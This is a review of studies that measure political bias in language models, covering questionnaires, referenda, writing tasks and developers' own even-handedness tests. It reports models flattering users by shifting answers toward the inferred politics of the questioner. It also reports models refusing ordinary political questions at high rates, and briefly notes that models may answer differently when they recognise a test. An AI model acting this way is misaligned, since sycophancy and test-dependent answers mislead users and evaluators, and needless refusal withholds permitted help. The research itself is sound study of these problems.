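The groups here could be two models, two languages, or one model before and after tuning. Label bias violates the condition, and so does an item that two models interpret differently. Models may also make different guesses about who is asking the same bare question, and *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* suggests that these guesses can affect their answers.

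Researchers test for invariance in people by fitting a statistical model to many respondents in each group. A language model is more like a single respondent, so *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* instead checks whether a comparison gives the same result when the language or the version of the test changes.

### Model size

Larger models can look more opinionated only because they follow a test's format better. This may explain part of the leftward trend that Debevc and colleagues report in Gemma and Qwen models.

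Questions with correct answers can separate ability from bias. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker, 2026) used BBQ, a benchmark about stereotypes in which the possible answers are two people and "unknown". One example describes a man and a woman at an engineering event and asks which is the engineer. If the text doesn't specify, "unknown" is correct. If the text identifies the woman as the engineer, "unknown" is a mistake and "the man" is a biased answer.

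The researchers tested ten small models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and SmolLM2 families with five prompts each. Accuracy rose with size in every family, from 49% to 89% in Qwen3, from 39% to 92% in Gemma 3 and from 32% to 43% in SmolLM2. Guessing would score about 33%, so the smallest SmolLM2 model could barely do the task, and its rate of biased answers is poor evidence of any stereotype. Bias showed no simple trend with size.

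They also tested five kinds of *quantization*, which means storing a model's numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Of the 50 quantized versions, 26 gave fewer biased answers than the original model, but 20 of those 26 also answered "unknown" more often when the text contained the answer. The most extreme case was a version of SmolLM2 1.7B, whose accuracy barely changed. It would seem fairer to someone who counted only biased answers, which fell by 15 percentage points, but its mistaken "unknown" answers rose by 16 points.

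Quantization moved the rate of biased answers in the same direction under all five prompts in only 14 of the 50 versions. If the direction under each prompt were a coin toss, we would expect about 3 such versions, so some of the effects are real. For the other 36, whether quantization raised or lowered bias depended on the prompt.

Political questions have no correct answers, so accuracy can't show whether a model is struggling, but reversing the options can help. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, had 43 models vote on 1,221 bills from Congress and 1,749 Supreme Court cases, and answer policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 US voters. Llama 3.2 1B, by far the smallest model, was the only one whose answers changed much when the researchers shuffled the options. It was also among the most liberal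 on both the bills and the court cases, but this may reflect its trouble with the format more than any opinion.

Asking for free text removes any effect of how answer options are laid out. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, collected 88,110 responses, nearly all in free text, from eleven models of 2023 and early 2024. They found that size had little effect in the tuned models. Llama 13B was close to Llama 7B, and Falcon 40B was close to Falcon 7B. One would expect this if small models look moderate in multiple-choice tests mainly because the layout affects them more, but two pairs of old models with a narrow range of sizes are not much evidence.

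### Base and instruction-tuned models

Invalid answers are the main obstacle to comparing a model before and after instruction tuning. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) drew 200 responses to each of its survey scenarios and found that base models gave far more invalid answers than tuned ones. The base models' valid answers also varied more, while the tuned models' answers varied less than those of human respondents. The paper warns against drawing strong conclusions from the base models' results.

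Faulborn and colleagues tried to cope with such instability by asking in many ways. They took 89 statements from the PCT and the World Values Survey, and had GPT-4 write a paraphrase and a political opposite of each. They combined these three versions with ten forms of the request, and a classifier sorted the answers into agreement, disagreement and neutrality. For statements from one side of politics, $B$ is the share of answers that agree minus the share that disagree. The overall score is

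$$\frac{B_{\text{right}} - B_{\text{left}}}{2}$$

which runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). A model that agrees with everything has $B = 1$ on both sides and scores zero, so a habit of agreeing can't pass for a political lean. But a model that answers at random or always stays neutral scores zero too.

In all three open families (Llama, Falcon and Mistral), the tuned versions scored further left than the base versions, which scored around zero. Those near-zero scores are not evidence of neutrality, because the base version of Llama 7B scored moderately left when the prompt asked for its opinion and strongly right when the prompt said "Please respond to the provided statement". The researchers also discarded about a third of all answers because the classifier was unsure of them, and kept relatively few from the base models.

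Aldahoul and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the election survey. They ran each version five times with "support" listed first and five times with "oppose" first, and took the most common answer to each question. They then placed the models on the scale that best summarized the differences between voters. The average strong Democrat in 2022 scored −3.06 on this scale.

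The base models mostly scored near the voters who identified with neither party, while the tuned models scored about −2.75 on the 2022 questions. Qwen moved 3.4 points to the left and Falcon 2.9, but Llama moved only 1.0 because its base version was already at −1.73. The researchers conclude that tuning creates the partisan lean or greatly amplifies it. Tuning might also partly reveal a lean that the smaller base models were too erratic to show.

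The researchers excluded a fourth model, Mistral Nemo, because its base version always chose the first option. The other three gave the same answer in both option orders on more than 85% of questions. That consistency rules out pure guessing but not a preference for the word "support", since a model that supports everything would give the same answer in both orders every time and still score near the centre.

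They also report that tuning made the models' opinions more consistent. They coded each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, and used the variance of a model's 46 answers as a measure of inconsistency. For answers coded this way, with an average of $m$, the variance is always

$$1 - m^2$$

so it depends only on how one-sided the answers are. The average variance of 0.60 across all the models they tested corresponds to about 82% of answers on one side, and the median voter's 0.79 to about 73%. A model that moves from the centre to the left must therefore become more "consistent" on this measure. The drop in variance after tuning restates the leftward shift, and it can't distinguish a base model with mixed opinions from one that answers at random, whose variance would be close to 1.

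In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) read the most probable option directly from the base and tuned versions of Llama 3. The models' Political Compass Test (PCT) scores appear to show that tuning made them less libertarian.

| | Economic, base | Economic, tuned | Social, base | Social, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | −0.62 | −0.99 | −4.62 | −1.33 |
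| Llama 3 70B | −0.49 | −4.24 | −4.31 | −2.72 |

But both base models score very near (0, −4.4), the score a model gets by strongly disagreeing with everything, so the social shift probably does not reflect a change of opinion.

The scores also depended on how the answers were read. The tuned 8B model scored (−1.0, −1.3) by option probabilities, but (−3.7, −3.9) in another part of the same study, where it wrote its answers. That difference is far larger than the apparent effect of tuning on its economic score. QM makes base models answer in the right format, but it doesn't solve the problem either, because their predictions stayed very close to the middle.

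### Model families

The clearest difference between families is that xAI's Grok models are further right on economics. Sakhawat and colleagues gave the PCT ten times to each of 26 models available in late 2025. Grok 4 averaged −0.4 on the economic axis, compared with −4.6 for Claude Sonnet 4, −5.4 for GPT-5 and −6.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a second experiment with seven models, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged +3.0 and was the only one right of centre. Using a different quiz, Bućan and colleagues also found that only Grok 4.3 was right of centre on economics. Aldahoul and colleagues found that Grok models were the most conservative on average.

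A difference that appears across several tests, prompts and model versions is unlikely to come from the format. Grok's difference from the other models is also fairly narrow, because the Grok models were about as libertarian as GPT-5 on the Political Compass Test's social axis. The two Grok versions are 3.4 points apart on economics, a wider gap than the one among Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini, so predicting one version's score from another's would be unwise.

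Other rankings change with the questions. GLM 5 Turbo was one of the most liberal models in the comparison with voters by Aldahoul and colleagues, but one of the most conservative on the bills from Congress. The prompts also assigned different roles, first a voter and then a member of the House, so the questions may not be the only cause.

A single score also hides differences between topics. Mistral Large gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing, whereas GPT-4o was close to strong Democrats or to their left on nearly everything. How far Mistral Large scores to the right of GPT-4o, if at all, therefore depends on how many policing questions the test contains.

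Rankings agree moderately well from one test to another. Faulborn and colleagues ranked their eleven models separately on the PCT and on the World Values Survey items. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.71 for economic questions and 0.60 for cultural ones, which means that about 8 of the 55 pairs of models were in opposite order on the two tests for economics, and about 11 for culture.

Two of GPT-3.5's answers illustrate the problem. The model agreed that people who refuse work should not expect society's support, which counts as right-wing on the Political Compass Test. It also agreed that the government should do more to ensure that everyone is provided for, which counts as left-wing on the World Values Survey. A person could hold both views, but a model that tends to agree with statements regardless of their content would give the same two answers.

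Sakhawat and colleagues report much closer agreement on economics, with correlations above 0.9 between the PCT and two other tests. These correlations apparently come from the seven-model experiment, where Grok scored far from the other models. In the average scores they publish for the 26 models, the PCT and 8 Values correlate at only about 0.7, and at about 0.6 without Grok 4.

The tests' social axes may not measure the same thing. The PCT's social score had almost no correlation (0.03) with the authority scale of a test called SapplyValues, but a correlation of 0.72 with its scale of cultural progressivism. The researchers conclude that the PCT's social axis reflects cultural values and not attitudes to authority. But the PCT's social score also correlated at 0.74 with the liberty scale of 8 Values, so SapplyValues could be the test that differs from the other two. Either way, a claim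 that one model is more authoritarian than another needs to specify the test.

### Why wording can seem to matter a lot or hardly at all

Röttger and colleagues changed GPT-3.5's position on the political compass by rewording the request. Sakhawat and colleagues used ten openings from that experiment and found that the choice of model explained 90% to 98% of the variance on the five axes in their main results, while the wording explained less than 2%. On SapplyValues' authority scale, which appears only in the appendix, the choice of model explained 73%.

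These results are compatible, because a share of variance depends on what else varies. If $\sigma_M$, $\sigma_P$ and $\sigma_R$ are the standard deviations due to the model, the prompt and everything else, the model's share is

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_P^2 + \sigma_R^2}$$

The seven models' economic scores ranged from −6.3 to +3.0. GPT-3.5's score differed by 1.7 points between two of the wordings, which is consistent with a standard deviation of about 0.6 over ten wordings. If all seven models had varied that much, the choice of model would still have explained about 96% of the variance. A difference of 1.7 points is large when measuring GPT-3.5's position alone, but small compared with the distance between Grok and Gemini. Wording can have a statistically significant effect on a model's scores, as Kamal and colleagues found, and still explain little of the variation in a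 diverse group of models.

Grok alone accounts for almost three quarters of the spread between the seven models. But the result doesn't depend on Grok, since the share calculated from the published averages is also about 96% for the other six models.

The bigger limitation is that the ten openings are very alike, and the rest of the prompt, including the order of the options, stayed fixed. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged −6.3 on economics with the ten openings, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but −5.3 with no opening. The small variance due to wording therefore doesn't capture the effect of even slightly larger changes to the prompt.

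Bućan and colleagues obtained nearly the opposite result with the same kind of analysis. They kept the wording fixed and told the models to adopt twelve political personas, from moderate to extreme. The persona explained 88% of the variance on economic questions and 93% on social questions, while the choice of model explained less than 3%. They point out that the two studies varied different things. Extreme personas are bound to account for a large share of the variance, so neither percentage describes language models in general.

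Aldahoul and colleagues measured agreement directly by rewording their voter prompt and comparing each model's new answers with its original ones. The average kappa was about 0.7, but this covers only the 33 of 43 models that took a side on at least half the questions under every wording. Leaving out models that often decline may make the whole group look more stable than it is.

### Sound rankings without sound positions

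A ranking can be right even if every score in it is wrong. Write model $m$'s score with prompt $p$ as

$$y_{mp} = a_m + b_p + c_{mp}$$

where $a_m$ is the model's average position, $b_p$ is the prompt's effect on all models, and $c_{mp}$ is its additional effect on that model. Comparing two models on the same prompt cancels $b_p$, however large it is. Only $c_{mp}$ can change the ranking.

Sakhawat and colleagues ran each opening only once per model, so they could not separate $c_{mp}$ from random variation. Together, $c_{mp}$ and random variation made up less than 3% of the variance on the PCT's economic axis, so the ranking of models barely depended on the opening. On the SapplyValues authority scale, they made up about a quarter of the variance. With the personas of Bućan and colleagues, $c_{mp}$ explained 8% of the variance on economics and 5% on social questions. This was three to seven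 times as much as the models' average positions explained, so a ranking under one persona is a poor guide to the ranking under another.

Language can also change rankings. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* reports these economic scores for the PCT, averaged over four runs.

| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.65 | −3.53 | −0.87 |
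| GPT-4o | −5.68 | −5.75 | −6.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.71 | −5.81 | −7.43 |
| Qwen 2.5 | −6.28 | −6.28 | −5.96 |
| Mistral Large | −4.87 | −6.59 | −6.18 |

On the economic axis, four of the ten pairs of models reverse their English order in Spanish, and four do so in French. On the social axis, four pairs reverse in Spanish and five in French. All four economic reversals in Spanish involve Mistral Large, which is the least left-wing model in English and the most left-wing in Spanish. The three OpenAI models are within 0.07 points of each other in English, so their order there is not meaningful.

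The researchers repeated the test with independent machine translations. The shifts between languages were very similar overall, with correlations of 0.94 or higher, but some details changed. Mistral Large moved 1.2 points to the left in Spanish instead of 1.7, which would make GPT-4o the most left-wing model by a small margin. When the researchers paraphrased the questionnaire in all three languages, GPT-3.5's rightward shift in Spanish disappeared, but about half of its shift in French remained. Scores on a different political test also varied by language, though the pattern of shifts was not the same.

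Screening out unstable models may remove much of the problem. The paper cites an experiment by Weeber and others that used statements from voting advice questionnaires and included only the six of fifteen models that had passed its robustness checks. The experiment found very few significant differences between five Western European languages.

Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, found shifts that models largely share. They had eleven models argue for a position, argue against it, and write neutrally on 14 topics in 16 languages. For each combination of model, language and topic, they measured where the neutral texts fell between the two sides. The average pattern of ten models across languages and topics predicted the eleventh model's pattern with a correlation of 0.61. Shared shifts belong to $b_p$, so they would not affect a comparison of models within one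 language. However, all the models received the same translated phrases, so the shifts could come partly from the translations.

In that experiment, only 12% of the total variance was systematic. Factors involving language explained 62% of that systematic part, and factors involving the model explained 12%. The rest of the total variance came from differences between the ten prompts within each combination, which varied in genre and aspect of the topic as well as wording. The method may also reduce the differences between models, because it measures each model against its own arguments. If a model's texts all lean left, its neutral text can still fall halfway between its arguments for the two sides.

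A researcher comparing two models can calculate the difference between their scores separately for each language and wording. GPT-5.2 is to the left of GPT-3.5 on economics in all three languages, but the gap is 0.06 points in English, 2.3 in Spanish and 6.6 in French. From the English scores alone, the two models would appear to hardly differ.

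## Whether questionnaire answers predict what models say elsewhere

Even if models rank the same in every language and wording, the ranking only describes how they answer questionnaires. People who quote such rankings usually care about how models behave in other tasks, such as whether a chatbot will slant an essay or a summary of a bill. A score has *predictive validity* if it predicts behaviour outside the test.

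### Repeatable scores that predict little

Noise in a score limits how well it can predict, but removing the noise doesn't create a relationship that isn't there. Let $\rho$ be the correlation a researcher would find between a questionnaire score and some behaviour if she could measure both without error, and let $R_q$ and $R_b$ be the reliabilities of her actual measurements. The correlation she observes will be about

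$$r = \rho\sqrt{R_q R_b}$$

If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9 and the measure of what models say elsewhere has a reliability of 0.5, a perfect true correlation ($\rho = 1$) would appear as an observed correlation of about 0.67. Making the questionnaire perfectly reliable would raise this only to 0.71. If $\rho$ is zero, averaging over more prompts would not raise the expected correlation above zero.

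Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave standard tests of sexism, racism and moral values to 17 models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models then wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and gave advice on everyday dilemmas. Their test answers mostly stayed the same after small rewordings, though reversing the answer options changed many of them. The tests also correlated with one another roughly as they do in people. But no test predicted behaviour on the matching task. For sexism and racism the correlations were negative, so models that scored as less prejudiced tended to show more bias in the tasks. Perhaps a model can learn to reject statements that sound sexist and still describe male and female candidates in different terms.

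The questions in such tests may be too broad. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, compared Big Five items with questions about the exact behaviour they were about to test, such as whether the model intended to play a card game carefully. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average across three tasks, about as well as in people. The best Big Five correlations were 0.06 to 0.07. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the correlation held for some behaviours but collapsed for sycophancy, which suggests that the model's earlier answers had been influencing its later behaviour. The separate-conversation results are the relevant ones for anyone who wants to use a questionnaire to predict what a model will write in a later essay.

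Those correlations compare one model with itself under different settings, whereas two experiments with 25 models each compared models with one another. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned questionnaire statements into matching scenarios, and the models' ranking on the statements often did not predict their ranking in the scenarios. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used 300 items about habits that models have, such as refusing too readily. The models described themselves consistently, but their descriptions did not predict their behaviour. Correcting for a low $R_b$ did not change that conclusion for four of the five traits.

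### Swiss questionnaires and Swiss referenda

None of these experiments concerned party politics. Barmettler tested whether a political questionnaire predicts how models vote on real proposals. Between January 2025 and March 2026, he put the Smartvote questions of 2023 to 72 models and kept 66, mostly dropping models that refused more than a quarter of the questions. He compared their answers on 67 questions with those of 184 members of the National Council from the six main parties. For a model's answer $a$ and a member's answer $b$, both on the scale from 0 to 100, agreement is

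$$100\left(1 - \frac{\overline{(a-b)^2}}{100^2}\right)$$

where the bar is an average over questions and over the party's members. Answering "yes" where a member answered "rather yes" costs 6.25 points on that question, and "yes" against "no" costs all 100.

All 66 models were in a small region to the left of the parliament's average. On the main left–right dimension, the models differed less from one another than members of the same party did in four of the six parties. The models generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party.

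Barmettler then had nine flagship models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, vote on 48 national referenda held between March 2021 and March 2026. The main version of the prompt contained the short summary from the government's official booklet, in German. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of these questions, which left eight models. (With the whole booklet in the prompt, it refused only 13%.)

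| | Smartvote | Referenda |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Four-point scale | Yes or no |
| Compared with | Answers of 184 members | Official recommendations of six parties |
| Arguments for and against in the main prompt | Yes | No |
| Correlation between party position and agreement, average of eight models | −0.77 | +0.34 |

For the last row, Barmettler ordered the parties from left to right and, for each model, correlated that order with the model's agreement. A value of −1 means agreement falls steadily from left to right. Agreement with the Social Democrats dropped by 37 points and with the Greens by 33, but with the centre-right FDP by only 6, so most models now agreed most with the party called the Centre. The change to +0.34 therefore doesn't mean the models became right-wing. The test comparing the two correlations gave a p-value of 0.008, the lowest possible with eight models, which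 means every model's correlation shifted in the same direction.

A model's position on Smartvote also did not predict whether it sided more with the Social Democrats or with the People's Party in the referenda (correlation −0.25, p = 0.55). This is weak evidence, because with only eight models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.8 to +0.6, and the models' Smartvote positions varied too little to predict much from.

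Barmettler favors the explanation that some models reject change once a proposal becomes concrete. Grok voted "yes" on 3 of the 48 referenda and Mistral on 8. Grok rejected 91% of the proposals where "yes" was the progressive vote and 94% of those where "yes" was the conservative vote. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that votes "no" on nearly everything will agree with them less even if its views haven't moved right. But the other six models voted "yes" about half the time, so their results need a different explanation. The distinction between abstract questions and concrete proposals is also not clear-cut, because Smartvote asks about specific policies such as a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month.

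The change of scale lowers agreement for every party. Barmettler argues that it cannot reverse the direction of a gradient, and therefore puts little weight on the size of the drops. The change of benchmark is harder to dismiss. If $\bar b$ is the average answer in a party, then

$$\overline{(a-b)^2} = (a-\bar b)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(b)$$

so on Smartvote a divided party loses points however close its average is to the model. A single official recommendation removes that penalty. The Swiss centre parties are usually less united than the left, so part of the shift towards the centre could come from this alone.

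Remembering referendum results could have a similar effect. GPT-5.4 voted with most Swiss voters in 97.9% of the referenda, and most of the results were probably in its training data. Barmettler argues that remembering the results would not determine which party a model agrees with, but the centre parties tend to be on the winning side of Swiss referenda, so a model that repeated the results would appear centrist. He also checked referenda held after each model's release and found no significant drop in agreement with voters, but for Command A and Llama 4 Maverick there were only eight such votes.

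One researcher wrote the prompts, with one wording for each instrument and the temperature at zero. For some models, the language of the question affected the answers as much as the instrument did. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four national languages on 98% of the referenda, but Mistral did so on only half. Mistral voted "yes" 17% of the time in German and 82% in Romansh, though it refused 42% of the Romansh questions. Its German votes did not predict its votes on the same proposals in another language well, so a questionnaire could hardly have predicted both.

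### Everyday requests

Far more people ask chatbots for help with writing than ask them to vote in a referendum. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* found that models' answers change when the answer options are removed, and much of the same team then built *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025), a test based on real requests. They extracted 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about", and 212 political issues from logs of chatbot conversations. Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative version, which gives about 2.5 million prompts. In November 2024, the researchers ran a quarter of them on eight models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, and used another model to classify the stance of each text.

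On 180 of the 212 issues, GPT-4o mini took the same stance in at least half of the texts it wrote from neutral prompts. It was mostly neutral on 69 of these issues and mostly for or against on the other 111. Some of those stances are uncontroversial, such as opposing domestic violence, but the model also consistently favoured gender-inclusive language. The eight models had very similar stances except on a few issues, notably Chinese politics, where Qwen was less critical than the others.

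Röttger and colleagues compared the texts with the opinions of American volunteers on a voting website for 20 issues. On 17, the models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters, so the leftward lean in questionnaires is not entirely due to their format. The models also seemed more extreme than the voters of either party on 10 issues, but this comparison is less fair. For example, Democrats were about evenly split on the death penalty, so their balance was near zero, while a model that is mildly against it in most of its texts scores strongly negative.

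Realistic prompts can be loaded too. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared two ways of making them. One inserted phrases into templates, as IssueBench does, and the other had Claude Opus 4.8 write whole prompts modelled on real ones. Both sets included requests for information, requests for the model's opinion, and writing tasks. The table shows how GPT 5.4 mini responded to the neutral prompts, on a scale from −2 to +2. Negative scores lean towards urgent climate action or more open immigration, and positive scores lean towards Ukraine.

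| Topic and request | Templates | Whole prompts written by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Climate, information | −1.63 | −0.39 |
| Climate, opinion | −1.03 | −0.30 |
| Climate, writing | −1.56 | −0.06 |
| Immigration, information | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Immigration, opinion | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| Immigration, writing | −0.46 | 0.00 |
| Russia and Ukraine, information | +0.79 | +0.06 |
| Russia and Ukraine, opinion | +1.16 | +0.26 |
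| Russia and Ukraine, writing | +1.36 | +0.02 |

The template phrase for climate change was "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which seems to imply that a response is needed, and the one for Ukraine included "the Russian invasion". Across six topics, responses averaged 0.48 points from neutral with templates and 0.07 with whole prompts. Climate and Ukraine account for 85% of that difference, so the problem lies more in particular phrases than in templates in general. Chalkidis wrote the phrases himself, whereas IssueBench often just names the issue, so IssueBench's results may be less affected. The prompts Claude wrote could also be more balanced than what real users type, but there were too few real prompts to use as a third set.

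He also questions what writing tasks measure. GPT 5.4 mini mostly complied when a user asked for a text on one side of an issue. When the request favoured urgent climate action, it scored −1.98 with both kinds of prompt. That result reflects compliance with the request more than the model's default position.

### Role-play and the developers' own tests

Another way to get a model to take a position is to put it under pressure. In *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026), eight models played a person in 20 scenarios, such as a dispute over forming a union at work. Each scenario has four stages, which introduce the conflict, add competing loyalties, impose a deadline and ask what the person sacrificed. Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the responses, although Claude was also one of the models tested. Commitment to a position averaged 3.08 out of 5 when the models answered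 a direct question and 4.47 in the scenarios, peaking at the deadline stage.

Stronger answers were not more stable. Paraphrasing the scenarios changed the judges' scores more in the later stages, although the models' overall political scores hardly changed between stages. The scenarios also force a choice, as the instructions in a closed questionnaire do, but within a story. The scale runs from −100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal), but the judges scored a deliberately balanced response at +15.5 rather than 0. Relative to that response, Claude's score of +24.8 is only about 9 points to the left, and Grok's −7.8 is about 23 points to the right.

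Developers have published tests in which an ideal model takes no side. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, each phrased five ways, from emotionally liberal to emotionally conservative. A grading model checked the responses for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering the sides unevenly, and refusing without good reason. The responses showed little bias on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and moderate bias on emotional ones, so an overall score depends on how many emotional prompts the test contains. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses to real users showed signs of political bias. That is a share of all responses, most of which aren't about politics, so it doesn't show how often political answers are biased.

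Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as one for an essay in favour of a policy and one for an essay against it. A pair counts as even-handed if the model helps both users equally well. The share of even-handed pairs was 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick. Sakhawat and colleagues had placed Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 six points apart on the economic axis of the PCT, but they were almost equally even-handed here, so the gap on the PCT did not predict a similar gap in the help they gave. Both results can be right, because a model that picks left-wing answers when it has to choose can still write equally good essays for both sides.

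The even-handedness scores can also depend on the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) and the grader. The Claude models, Grok and Llama ran with their developers' system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one, and Anthropic reports that such prompts can make an appreciable difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded all the responses, including its own, and GPT-5 agreed with its even-handedness grades 92% of the time. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders disagreed most on Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a polite, neutral reply that didn't do what the user had asked.

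Amayuelas and colleagues applied a similar procedure to texts from eleven models, using three graders from different developers. The share of even-handed pairs ranged from 86% to 97% depending on the grader, a larger difference than Anthropic found between GPT-5 and Gemini. The graders did agree that the failures were concentrated on gender, immigration and climate change, so it may be easier to establish which topics a model falls short on than how often it does so.

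Paired prompts also need a baseline, because two long answers always differ somewhat. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models identical descriptions of alleged war crimes and other violations, with the attacking and attacked countries swapped. They also tested changing only the wording of the opening sentence, which produced substantial inconsistency between answers. Swapping the countries added 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 15. Without this comparison, the researchers would have counted all of the inconsistency as political bias.

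### Who seems to be asking

A model's answer can depend on who it thinks is asking as well as on the question. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, by Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), tested this in April 2026 with six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With no information about the questioner, all six leaned left on the PCT, on a Pew Research Center political quiz and on 1,540 Pew survey questions. The researchers then took the 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most and added one sentence about who was asking.

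| Questioner | Share of questions on which models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% |
| University researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of "not stated" |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative questioner moved the models' answers about eight times as far as the progressive one did. Törnberg and Schimmel suspected that the models already assumed a left-leaning questioner when nobody was named. When they asked the models to describe the likely questioner, 94% of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. On the 30 most partisan questions, the models answered 75% of the time that the unnamed questioner wanted to hear the Democrats' preferred answer, compared with 87% for the progressive Democrat and 19% for the conservative Republican.

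If this account is right, a score is an average over possible questioners. Let $y(a)$ be the model's average answer to questioner $a$, and $P(a \mid \text{prompt})$ the weight the prompt leads it to give that questioner. Then

$$\text{score} = \sum_a P(a \mid \text{prompt})\, y(a)$$

Direct questions and batteries both look like surveys, so with either one a model would guess that the person asking is most likely a researcher. A battery could make the model more certain of this, as seems to happen with personality tests. Paraphrasing the question or shuffling the options wouldn't change the guess, because the prompt would still look like a survey. QM prompts also consist of survey questions, so the same guess could shift a model's predictions for every politician at once. The sixty answers probably affect those predictions more than the guess does, but Törnberg and Schimmel did not test QM.

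Suppose that a model sides with Democrats on 90% of questions from progressives, 75% from people it knows nothing about and 30% from conservatives. If these groups make up 20%, 60% and 20% of its users, the average over users is 69%. An audit that tells the model nothing about the user would report 75%, which is close to that average but 45 points too high for conservatives.

The experiment does not show how much of the usual left lean comes from trying to please a questioner whom the model presumes to be an academic. When the questioner was a retiree or an "ordinary American", the answers to the 30 questions moved right by less than a tenth as much as they did for the conservative Republican. If the lean were mainly an attempt to please academics, the answers to these questioners should have moved more. A model might also report that the questioner wants a certain answer because the model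 itself rates that answer best. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the lean under ordinary test conditions is real, and do not claim that a neutral prompt would remove it.

The sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" is also ambiguous, since a model could take it as a request for a conservative answer. Törnberg and Schimmel argue against this reading partly because the models that leaned furthest left also shifted the most to the right, with a correlation of 0.80. But if all six models end up in roughly the same position when given the sentence, those that start further left have to shift more, whatever the reason for the shift.

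Models also adjust to the user's politics when writing free text. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) had 13 models comment on short news items. The prompt included a description of the user's political type, an opinion in the user's voice, both, or neither. The models that shifted most in response to opinions were not necessarily those that shifted most in response to descriptions. A test that gives only the questioner's party therefore can't reliably predict how a model will respond to a user who argues for a position without naming a party.

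Questionnaire answers may not even predict whether a model moves further for liberals or for conservatives elsewhere. In the survey questions, models moved much further for conservatives, but in OpenAI's test, emotional liberal prompts pulled models away from objectivity more than emotional conservative ones did. Chalkidis found that GPT 5.4 mini mostly followed users towards the side it already favoured. When Claude's prompts asked for information on immigration, the model scored −0.78 if the prompt favoured openness and −0.04 if it favoured restriction. One possible reason is that survey answers start so far left that they have little room to move further left, while free text usually starts near the middle.

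The Algorithms+Elections Project found a small shift among real ChatGPT users, so ordinary conversations may also have weaker effects than bluntly stating one's party.

### What fixed questions still offer

A fixed question with fixed options needs no grader. Most tests of free text about politics use a model to classify the responses, so the results depend partly on that model's standard of balance. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) uses both formats for this reason. Researchers can compare its numerical multiple-choice results directly across conditions and use its open questions to check whether a result depends on the agree/disagree format.

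Human benchmarks are much easier to find for questionnaires. Barmettler could compare each model with 184 politicians on the same 67 questions, whereas IssueBench had voter data for only 20 of its 212 issues. Without such data, a researcher can report that a model usually writes in favour of a policy, but not how this compares with human opinion.

Fixed items let researchers follow models over time. Barmettler compared 12 pairs of older and newer models on Smartvote and found no sign of a general drift, since six moved one way and six the other. A realistic test can also keep its prompts fixed, but if its grader changes, the old responses must be regraded.

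Questionnaires have had some success in predicting what models write elsewhere. They place most models left of centre, and IssueBench found the same lean in essays and blog posts on American issues. It is much harder to predict which of two models will lean further, or how either will behave in a given task. Debevc and colleagues found that giving models a political role changed how they classified texts in sensitive tasks, but they do not claim that a model's position on the political compass translates simply into harm.

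When a test's questions are fixed and public, developers can train on them, deliberately or not, and a model that recognizes the test may answer it differently from an ordinary request. Smartvote partly avoids this by writing new questions for each election, but this makes results harder to compare across its four-year cycles. A researcher could link the results by giving the same models both the old and the new questionnaire in an election year.
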